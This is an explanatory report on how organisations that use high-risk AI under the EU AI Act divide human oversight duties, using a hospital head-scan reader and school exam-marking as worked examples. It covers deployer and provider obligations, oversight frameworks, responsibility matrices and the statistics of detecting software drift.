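# Who oversees high-risk AI inside the organisations that use it

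## What the law asks of an organisation that uses high-risk AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and step in to reduce the risks of using it. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads CT scans of the head and moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologists' queue. It works well for a year. Then the hospital replaces a scanner, the new images look slightly different, and the software starts to miss small bleeds, so some urgent scans wait behind routine ones. A radiologist who opens one of them sees only a single late scan. The head of department could see a pattern, but only if somebody has been counting the late scans. The company that made the software may know that a change of scanner causes trouble, but it cannot see what happens to this hospital's patients. The example raises the question of who should notice the problem.

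The starting point in the European Union is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which the European Parliament and the Council amended in July 2026. The Act places some duties on the company that supplies a high-risk system and others on the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. No article assigns oversight duties to particular people or bodies within the hospital, such as the radiologist, the head of department or the board. Each hospital, school or public office that uses such a system has to decide how to divide those duties.

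### Providers and deployers

The company in the example is the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. The radiologist who looks at the output all day is normally neither the provider nor the deployer.

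In its guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, the European Commission, the EU's executive, defines the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how people use it. This "does not necessarily require technical control", as the law firm Jones Walker notes in *Label Me This* (2026), so a hospital that rents software running on somebody else's servers is still its deployer. The test is harder to apply when a junior doctor pastes patient notes into a chatbot that the hospital never approved, because the hospital did not decide to deploy it.

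An individual can also be a deployer. A self-employed dermatologist who buys an AI tool for judging moles has the same duties as a hospital would, including the duty to assign an overseer, who in a one-person practice is the dermatologist. A private tutor who marks pupils' practice papers with AI is also a deployer, but will seldom have a high-risk system to oversee, because the Act's high-risk uses in education concern schools, universities and other training institutions.

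Deployers can also become providers unintentionally. Article 25 lists three ways: putting their own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a university that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to mark final essays changes its purpose, and so becomes the provider, if the supplier had clearly ruled out such uses. But if the supplier's sales material promotes exam marking, a ban in the terms of service will not help the supplier, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Since the July amendments, the original supplier must normally give a new provider documentation, known failure modes and technical access. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so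 the university would have to meet a provider's duties without any right to the supplier's help.

### Which systems in education and health are high-risk

The Act applies its strictest rules short of a ban to high-risk AI systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. These laws cover medical devices, and software that informs a diagnosis generally needs the outside assessment, so the head-scan reader is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as another example.

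A system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education. A system on the list can be exempt under Article 6(3) if its task is narrow and procedural, merely prepares an assessment, improves work that a person has already finished, or detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them. A system that profiles individuals can never be exempt this way. The table sorts examples from the Commission's draft and from its *Education and vocational training* page. The right-hand column includes systems outside the list and systems that Article 6(3) exempts.

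| Listed use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and assignment | Evaluating applications for a place; allocating pupils to schools; deciding who qualifies for a scholarship | A chatbot that explains entry requirements; software that sorts and translates application files |
| Assessment | Marking work that counts towards a final grade | Pronunciation feedback for the learner alone; averaging marks that students already have |
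| Level placement | Placing new students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes; classifying pupils with special educational needs | Course suggestions based on a student's own stated interests |
| Exam monitoring | Watching candidates for signs of cheating, online or in the hall | Plagiarism checks on homework |
| Emergency triage | Ranking patients in an emergency department; classifying emergency calls by urgency | Transcribing emergency calls; booking appointments; estimating healing times to manage beds |
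| Eligibility for care | Allocating scarce home-care hours; flagging sickness-benefit claims for investigation | Summarising medical reports for a case handler who must still review them |

In assessment, the high-risk category covers summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, but not formative evaluation, which helps a student improve along the way. The two are harder to separate in a classroom. The European Commission describes a learning assistant that reports each student's grades, strengths and weaknesses at the end of a unit. The reports are mostly feedback, but the system is high-risk because the teacher also uses them to decide grades at the end of term. If the supplier had sold the assistant for feedback only and teachers began to grade from it on their own initiative, the school would have changed the system's purpose, and Article 25 could make the school the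 provider.

An emergency triage tool is high-risk as a product if it counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment, and as a listed use if it only orders the waiting patients, with no clinical assessment or diagnosis. The eligibility-for-care category covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, for example by a private firm to which a municipality has outsourced its home-care applications. It also includes software that invites people to preventive screening, such as mammograms, if the software evaluates who is eligible.

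Many of these systems leave the final decision to a person, but under the Commission's draft they are still high-risk, because classification depends only on a system's purpose. The Commission applies this to placement tools, where teachers may accept or override every recommendation, and to software that alerts an emergency call-taker to a life-threatening call but leaves the call-taker to decide what to do. Any other reading would defeat the Act, because providers could leave the high-risk category by writing a human reviewer into the instructions, and would then avoid the rules that make human review effective.

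Human involvement matters indirectly, as evidence of how narrow the system's task is. The Commission's draft illustrates the boundary between high-risk and exempt systems with two chatbots that help a case handler decide on applications for care. One answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility, and is high-risk because its answers shape the decision. The other supplies facts such as the applicant's age, which the case handler must review, and is exempt. The boundary is less convincing for summaries. A summary of a medical report that omits a symptom can steer a case handler just as a warning flag can, yet the draft exempts only the summary. The exemption relies on the case handler going back to the report, which may not happen in a busy office.

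### Article 14 for the provider, Article 26 for the deployer

The Act does not formally define human oversight. Two of its articles give the term its meaning and set out the basic division of labour.

Article 14 governs how the provider builds the system. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some of the measures they build in, and others they identify for the deployer to carry out. Together these must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

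- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider of the head-scan reader might build in a control that lets radiologists reorder the queue. It might also instruct hospitals to recheck the software's accuracy after any change of scanner.

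Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as deployer once it has the system. The text is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Under paragraph 2, the hospital must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions for use, and make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Before using the system at work, it must inform affected staff and their representatives. If a system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about people, the hospital must inform those people too.

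Paragraph 5 is the relevant one for the missed bleeds. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The hospital is therefore supposed to notice the problem and stop using the software, but the radiologist who suspects a problem may lack the power to suspend it, and whoever has that power may never look at a scan.

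Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer to fill that gap. It preserves the "deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. This freedom covers only how the measures are carried out. A hospital may choose whether a radiologist, a physicist or a committee rechecks the software after a scanner change, but it may not skip a recheck that the instructions call for. The paragraph also leaves other law in place, so a doctor's professional duties towards the patient are unchanged. The latitude makes sense because a village school and a university hospital could hardly organise oversight in the same way. As a result, two hospitals with the same software can divide the work quite differently and both comply.

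### The timetable and the July 2026 amendments

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An exam-marking system will therefore come under the rules eight months before the head-scan reader.

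The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first date. Its recitals attribute the need for change to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems, on quality management for providers.

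In May 2026, before the final amendments, the Commission said that systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged diagnostic tool for years with no duty under Article 26 to assign someone to oversee it.

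The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but two of its changes affect oversight. One, in the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit certain requirements for products such as medical devices where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, and it may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of the head-scan reader may therefore end up answering for oversight design mainly under medical device law, while the hospital must still assign overseers under Article 26.

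The second change concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. It used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Now they must "take measures to support the development" of it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators thought the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was burdensome for small ones. The amendment does not change the requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary training, so it does not allow a school to stop training them.

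Official guidance is also behind schedule. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Even a final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also planned to publish guidelines in 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers, listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but these do not seem to have appeared either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are separate and deal with telling people about AI and labelling its output. The nearest thing to help for deployers is a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 requires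 some of them to carry out before first use. The Commission is taking comments on the template until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A hospital or university drawing up its oversight arrangements this winter has to work from the text of Article 26 and its provider's instructions for use.

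## Splitting oversight into tasks and levels

Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to competent people, but it does not list the jobs involved. These jobs include correcting a wrong result on one scan, noticing that the software misses more bleeds than it did in the spring, and checking that the hospital keeps its logs. Each needs different information, skills and powers, so a hospital that simply assigns "oversight" to its radiologists will probably leave some of the work undone.

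A detailed framework for dividing up the work of oversight grew out of a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on the seminar, which included computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) published the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They tried it on four cases (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the reading of head CT scans) by filling in a template that documents who oversees what. The exercise suggests that people can use the framework and that it reveals overlooked problems, but it did not measure whether oversight organised this way prevents more harm.

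### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to appoint people to it and train them. A radiologist who happens to spot a mistake is doing their job well, but may have no oversight role.

They separate the work that people do with an AI system, the task layer, from the work of watching over it, the oversight layer. In their head-scan example, the task is to find acute bleeding and make a diagnosis. The task layer also includes the software that marks suspicious areas, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the hospital's protocols and IT systems. The oversight layer has its own task, reducing the risks that arise in the task layer, and its own technology, staff and organisation. These include software that records diagnoses for audits, a senior radiologist who audits decisions, safety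 officers who watch for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change), and the time and reporting channels that the hospital gives these people.

Overseers monitor how the work is organised as well as the software. If the software is accurate but the night rota leaves no time to check its output, the problem is the rota, and the remedy is to change it. The radiologist on duty sees this problem every night but cannot change the rota.

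Overseers work in a loop. They monitor the task, assess the risk in what they see, decide whether to act, and intervene. An intervention changes the task, so they go back to monitoring. A radiologist can complete the loop alone in a minute. For example, the software flags a bleed that is not there, and the radiologist judges that the false alarm could harm the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Across a department, the same loop involves several parties. In the example Gaube and colleagues give, clinical safety officers review the pattern of errors, a governance committee limits the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the conditions affected and reports to the supplier.

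Monitoring works only if the right information exists and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works only if the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical action is available. A hospital can check every oversight assignment against these conditions. For example, a safety officer assigned to watch for drift cannot do so without access to the logs, even if the job description is clear.

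The framework describes roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist who makes a diagnosis with the software is a user and belongs to the task layer. The same radiologist exercises oversight when overriding a wrong output. The AI Act permits this double role. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained that overseers can be employees who use the system for their own work, or outsiders.

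However, Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that someone in this double role, who has to act for the work to get done, knows the system well but may lack critical distance from it. A radiologist with forty scans waiting, for example, has a reason to accept what the software suggests. Where nobody else could plausibly do the job, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent overseer at another level.

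### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs while the system is in use, and can stop harm before it happens. Systemic oversight deals with behaviour across many cases, and prevents future harm by changing the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The table summarises their account of the levels for head scans.

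| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overseers watch | One output at a time, against the image and the patient's history | Alert rates, clusters of errors and overrides, incident reports | Audit findings, incident notifications, signs of use outside the approved purpose |
| When | Continuously, during clinical work | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | At scheduled audits and after serious incidents |
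| Who | Reporting radiologists | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they can do | Ignore or override the output, seek a second opinion | Recalibrate, retrain, restrict or suspend the software; change protocols and training | Demand retraining, restrict use, withdraw approval |

The levels of oversight do not match the division between the hospital and the provider. Retraining the software is a systemic intervention, but a hospital can rarely retrain a product it has bought. It can restrict the software, suspend it or ask the provider for a correction. In the insulin case, patients are involved too. They override doses in real time, while clinicians review the data every quarter and the manufacturer issues software updates. For each intervention in the table, a hospital has to check whether its own staff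 can carry it out.

The same levels apply to an exam-marking system. A teacher who corrects the mark on one essay is doing real-time oversight. An examinations officer who compares the marks of a whole year group, and finds that the system undermarks pupils writing in a second language, is doing systemic oversight. Compliance oversight would include checking that candidates know about the system.

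Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that the AI Act's concept of human oversight is narrower, because it covers only work done while the system is in use, by people who can intervene in its operation. Real-time oversight fits this concept, but much systemic work fits better under the deployer's separate duty to monitor the system, in Article 26(5). Appointing overseers under Article 26(2) therefore does not determine who counts the system's errors.

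### A fault that no single radiologist can see

This invented example shows why the counting matters. A department has twenty radiologists and software that looks for bleeds on head scans. In a normal quarter, 250 scans show a real bleed, and the software misses 10% of them. After an update, it misses 20%.

Each radiologist reads 12.5 of the 250 scans on average. The software used to miss 1.25 of these, and now misses 2.5. The standard deviation measures how far a count typically strays from its average by chance. For *n* cases and a miss rate *p*, it is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which before the update was √(12.5 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 1.06. The rise of 1.25 misses is about 1.2 standard deviations, so a radiologist could easily mistake it for chance. Even before the update, two or three of the twenty radiologists would typically see three or more misses in a quarter. After it, about five would see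 one miss or none, and could reasonably believe that the software worked as well as before.

For the whole department, misses rise from 25 to 50. The standard deviation is now √(250 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.7, so the rise is more than 5 standard deviations, which chance almost never produces. Extra misses grow in proportion to the number of cases, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With twenty times as many cases, the same fault therefore produces a rise about 4.5 times as large when measured in standard deviations.

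The interval between reviews matters for the same reason. The rise would be 3 standard deviations over a month's cases (about 83) but only 1.5 over a week's (about 19), so a weekly count in this department would mostly show noise.

Pooling can also hide a fault. Suppose the miss rate doubles on only one of five scanners, which produces 50 of the department's 250 scans with bleeds. Misses in the department rise from 25 to 30, about 1 standard deviation, while misses on that scanner rise from 5 to 10, about 2.4 standard deviations. Staff will see the larger change only if somebody thinks of splitting the figures by scanner. Gaube and colleagues list this kind of masking, along with incomplete logs, among the ways systemic oversight of head scans can fail.

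The method works only if somebody later confirms each miss and records it. A radiologist who finds a bleed that the software did not flag has to record the miss as well as write the report. If the radiologist overlooks the bleed too, the department may learn of it only from a second reading, a later scan or the patient's return to hospital. The department also needs to know the total number of bleeds, because a rise in misses could be due to a rise in bleeds.

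Incomplete recording does little harm if the share of misses recorded stays constant. If radiologists record 40% of misses throughout and the misses double, the recorded count rises from 10 to 20, still an increase of more than 3 standard deviations. But if they record every miss at first, and only half once they have grown used to the software's failures, the recorded count stays at 25 even though the misses have doubled.

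### Overseeing the overseers

Counting the software's misses does not test whether the radiologists catch them. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, therefore distinguishes two degrees of oversight. First-degree overseers take part in a decision and can change its outcome, like a doctor who weighs a treatment suggestion. Second-degree overseers can correct the system and the first-degree overseers afterwards, through audits, reviews and appeals. Laux's example is Meta, the owner of Facebook, where human moderators decide on some posts and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a post that the company's partly automated system had removed.

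The distinction overlaps with the three levels, since a senior radiologist who audits reports is both a systemic overseer and a second-degree one. Laux argues for having such people on the grounds that institutions should plan for overseers who lack competence or have the wrong incentives, much as democracies limit the powers of officials in case they abuse them. Overseers of either degree can fall short. A doctor may have too little time to form an independent judgement, and an outside auditor may go easy on a client in the hope of another contract. Rotating auditors reduces that temptation but gives them less experience with the systems they audit.

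The two degrees of oversight also need different skills. A doctor has to know medicine and how to work with the software, while someone who audits the software for bias may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education. This is a good reason not to automatically give the audit to the most senior clinician. It is less clear who should check the auditors. Laux suggests that institutions with comparable expertise could check one another, and wants the results of overseers' performance tests published, especially in the public sector. A large hospital group could do something similar by having its hospitals audit each other, but a single school could not.

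### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Many policies still describe oversight in older terms, which an EU expert group used in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The law firm Kramer Levin explains them in its summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. With a human on the loop, people can take part in designing the system and monitor it in use. With a human in command, people oversee the system as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether to use it.

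Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the terms to risk, with examples from clinical trials. Software that selects participants for a trial needs a researcher in the loop to confirm its selections. Software that processes reports of non-serious side effects can run by itself, with a person on the loop to take the cases it cannot handle. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the software's predictions of safety risks. That role is hard to tell apart from a human in the loop. "In command" better describes what leadership decides, such as whether to buy the software at all.

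Baum and Laux replace the loop metaphor with a test of whether the system produces an outcome if the person does nothing. Suppose a tool places new students in language classes. If a placement takes effect only once a teacher approves it, the teacher is in the loop and works like a gate. If it takes effect on Friday unless the teacher objects, the teacher is on the loop and works like a switch. Baum and Laux reserve the term oversight for people on the loop who are prepared and able to intervene. A teacher who must approve every placement and does so without looking is in the loop but does not provide oversight. This revises Laux's earlier scheme, which counted taking part in the decision as first-degree oversight.

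Rubber-stamping is a common problem when teachers approve placements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes control in the loop as the strongest and slowest kind of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. A school that keeps the approval step may still need someone else to check a sample of the approved placements.

Baum and Laux also divide work on the loop by its timing. Synchronous overseers can intervene before an output takes effect. Asynchronous overseers review past cases and change how the system behaves in future. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors reviewed records of students' chats with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers after the students had received them. Anticipatory overseers set limits before the system runs and revise them based on experience. Real-time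 oversight is roughly the synchronous kind, and systemic oversight combines the other two.

Setting limits in advance matters most for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that checking every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They want people to decide in advance what an agent may do and when it must hand over to a person. Policies built on the older trio easily overlook that somebody in the organisation has to write those rules.

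### One accountable party for each task

A responsibility matrix names the person who does the work, which none of these terms do. It lists tasks down the side and job functions along the top, and each cell holds a letter. R (responsible) marks whoever does the work, A (accountable) marks whoever answers for the result, C (consulted) marks those who give their views beforehand, and I (informed) marks those who hear about it afterwards. The matrix is often called RACI after these letters, and Norway has one for AI in hospitals.

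Several people can share the work, but only one can be accountable for it. The University of California, San Francisco's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* requires every row to have an R (responsible) and allows only one A (accountable). *Stakeholder Management and RACI* (Project Management Institute, 2026) reasons that two accountable people will end up arguing and that, with none, somebody will drop the task. If two managers both answer for suspending the head-scan software, each can wait for the other to act and later blame the other. The rule is a project management convention and does not come from research on AI oversight. An invented matrix for the head-scan software might look like this:

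| Task | Reporting radiologists | Quality lead | Head of radiology | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong output | A/R, each for their own scans | | | |
| Record confirmed misses | R | A | | |
| Compare miss rates every month | C | R | A | I |
| Decide whether to suspend the software | C | C | A/R | I |

Checking the matrix by row and by column exposes mistakes. The University of Washington's *RACI Instructions* (2024) include checks for rows with no R, where nobody will do the work, and for rows with no A or more than one. They also warn against giving every A to one person, who may become a bottleneck. In a hospital, that person is likely to be the head of department. Even if the matrix makes the head of radiology accountable, the hospital remains the deployer and still owes the duties in Article 26.

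### How a split fails

Dividing oversight creates gaps. The most common is probably that radiologists correct wrong outputs without reporting them, which protects patients but hides faults from the people at the systemic level. Another gap arises when the person who notices a problem lacks the power to act on it. For example, a quality lead who sees the miss rate double may have to wait weeks for the next meeting of the committee that can suspend the software.

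Outsourcing can also leave a gap in oversight. Gaube and colleagues note that hospitals sometimes send out-of-hours scans to teleradiology companies, which may use different AI systems. The hospital's own figures then exclude those night-time scans, when tired staff and urgent cases may make errors more harmful.

When nobody works at the systemic level, people on the front line tend to be blamed. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients are blamed for failures that began inside an opaque system. In the invented department, a radiologist could face a complaint over a late diagnosis, although nobody with 12.5 cases a quarter could have known that the miss rate had doubled.

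Adding overseers does not necessarily close the gaps, because people may do less when they know somebody else is also watching. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk, the diffusion of responsibility, when they filled in the template for their hiring case. In that case, software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Its transcripts are worse when the sound is poor, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. A technician who monitors benchmarks and fairness measures across all applicants and a compliance officer who assesses whether reported problems are fairness issues can each stop the scoring. They report to each other and act at their own discretion, so neither has to act first and each might leave the problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues analysed this arrangement on paper and did not observe a hiring team.

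Experiments on older kinds of automation suggest that the risk is real. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, two aviation studies found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In two other studies, on automated decisions in a chemical plant, people checked the automation less when they worked in pairs, and in one of these the pair together checked no more than a single person. In all four studies, two people did the same job at the same time, so the results are stronger evidence against duplicate checks than against giving overseers different jobs.

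In the hiring case, a clearer division would make the technician accountable for stopping the software once the scores of any group of applicants shift by more than a fixed amount. The compliance officer would decide whether the scoring may resume. Each also needs a named deputy so that someone is in charge when they are on holiday.

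## What the provider must supply and how cooperation works

Much of the work in the matrix for the head-scan software depends on information the hospital does not have. The quality lead needs to know how many bleeds the software missed in the provider's own tests to judge a miss rate properly. The head of radiology could more easily decide whether to suspend the software after hearing whether other hospitals had seen the same fault. The provider cannot tell how the software performs on this hospital's patients unless somebody reports it. The AI Act requires providers and the organisations that use their systems to share information with each other, but it leaves gaps, and a hospital or school can close some of them only by contract.

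### What the instructions for use must contain

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use with every high-risk system and lists what they must contain at a minimum. The table follows the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page and adds invented examples for the head-scan software.

| The instructions must state | What the hospital could do with it |
|---|---|
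| Who the provider is and how to reach it | Know whom to call when misses rise |
| The intended purpose | Check whether it covers children, or patients who have just had surgery |
| The accuracy found in testing, and known circumstances that affect it | Compare its own miss rate; recheck after a change of scanner |
| Known circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse | Warn staff not to treat an unflagged scan as a normal one |
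| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Watch more closely where the software is weaker |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | Set the scanners correctly |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | Teach staff what a flag means |
| Changes that the provider planned in advance | Tell an expected update from an unexpected one |
| The human oversight measures | Decide who carries out each one |
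| Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Plan maintenance and rechecks |
| How to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant | Count alerts by week and by scanner |

The accuracy figures are especially useful to a hospital that has just installed the software and has no past results of its own for comparison. Suppose the instructions give a miss rate of 10%, and the hospital counts 40 misses among its first 250 scans with bleeds, where it would expect 25. The excess of 15 is about 3 standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance. The hospital can then check whether any of the circumstances that the instructions list as affecting accuracy, such as very small bleeds or an untested model of scanner, could explain the excess.

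Article 13 does not explicitly require the provider to state how long a competent person needs to check an output, or at what error rate a hospital should stop using the system. According to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, deployers should be able to evaluate the system's functionality as well as understand it. But Article 13 gives them no test data or trial period.

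### What the system must let overseers do

Overseers need software that supports oversight as well as good instructions. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists the five abilities that the provider must make possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". For each, the provider supplies the means, and the deployer supplies a competent person with time to use them.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and spot unexpected behaviour, so they need an interface that shows more than single results. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses an insulin pump as an example. Doctors see in medical language whether the doses are having the right effect, and technicians see the same information in technical terms.

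They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. AESIA suggests a forced error mode, where the system deliberately gives wrong outputs to test whether people notice. That would be dangerous in a live emergency queue, so a hospital would do better to use it in training, on old scans. How well radiologists can resist the bias is a separate problem.

To interpret an output correctly, the overseer needs an explanation of it. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the result to change. In its example of a system that grants aid to families, a refused family would learn what conditions would have led to acceptance. A caseworker could use the same explanation to notice that the system had relied on an outdated income figure.

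Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. An override button may not achieve this if the system has already sent the output elsewhere. For example, if an exam-marking system sends its marks straight to the student register, a teacher who corrects a mark in the marking system must be sure that it also changes in the register.

Finally, overseers must be able to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. For the head-scan software, a safe state might be a queue ordered by the referring doctors' urgency ratings. If the stop button left the scans in an arbitrary order, radiologists would hesitate to press it.

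The last two abilities are hard to provide for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an automatic kill switch works only if somebody can specify in advance what should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. An agent that has emailed rejection letters to applicants cannot take them back. The paper concludes that Article 14(4) assumes a degree of control that is difficult to establish over agents. A school could respond by letting the agent draft such letters but not send them.

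### Measures built in and measures left to the deployer

Under Article 14(3), the provider builds some oversight measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. For example, if an exam-marking system is unreliable near the pass mark, the provider could program it to withhold every borderline mark until a teacher has opened the essay, or write in the instructions that a teacher should review all borderline essays. The built-in measure works even when nobody remembers the instructions, but it cannot make the teacher read the essay carefully.

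The Act lets the provider choose built-in measures, measures for the customer to carry out, or both. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use, but the Act does not give priority to built-in measures, so providers have some room to shift work onto their customers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had little practical control over the risk. Before buying, a hospital can check for this by asking why the software does not carry out each measure in the instructions automatically.

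AESIA describes a division of labour that goes beyond this choice. The provider writes guides for governing the system in use, and the deployer adapts them to its own structure and procedures. The deployer also runs acceptance tests before it starts using the system. For example, it could have the exam-marking system mark last year's essays and compare the marks with the teachers'. Article 14 sets the number of people in only one case, remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

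### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

Suppose the instructions for the exam-marking system require a second teacher to re-mark every borderline essay, and a school decides it cannot spare the staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not oblige the school to do the re-marking. In their view, the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. The duty to monitor covers only observing the system and suspending its use when risks arise. The only explicit duty on oversight is to assign it to competent people. They find this odd, since deployers are closest to what the system does in practice.

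The wording of Article 26 suggests the opposite. Paragraph 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use a system in accordance with its instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to contain the human oversight measures, so a school that leaves out the re-marking is not using the system as instructed. Gardhouse and colleagues do not cite paragraph 1 in this part of their argument.

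Paragraph 3 supports the same reading, because it leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Article 27 also implies that deployers implement these measures, because the fundamental rights impact assessment must describe how they do so "according to the instructions for use".

The best argument for Gardhouse and colleagues' position is that "use" could mean only operating the software, such as giving it the right kind of file, and not the staffing around it. Paragraph 3 also creates no duty of its own and only limits the effect of paragraphs 1 and 2. But a narrow meaning of "use" fits badly with the reference to organisational measures, which would normally include staffing.

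AESIA reads the law more strictly than Gardhouse and colleagues, and says that the deployer must implement the measures. It bases this on Article 14(3), which is weaker support than Article 26(1) because Article 14 is addressed to providers. The stricter reading is probably correct, but no court has settled the point, and a school should assume that the measures bind it. If the school cannot carry out a measure, it can ask the provider to approve an alternative in writing. It can also argue that a measure beyond the means of an ordinary school was never "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", as Article 14(3) requires. Until the provider agrees, it is safest not to use the system for that task.

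As Gardhouse and colleagues argue, much depends on what the provider writes. An instruction that "a qualified teacher should supervise the system" gives the school hardly anything specific to implement, and the law cannot make the school's duty more precise than the instruction.

### What the deployer must report, and in what order

Information flows back to the provider under Article 26(5), which sets different duties for different situations.

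| Situation | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|
| Normal use | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider |
| Reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk | Without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use |
| A serious incident | Immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
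| A serious incident, and the provider cannot be reached | Follow the reporting rules in Article 73, which normally bind the provider, as far as they fit |

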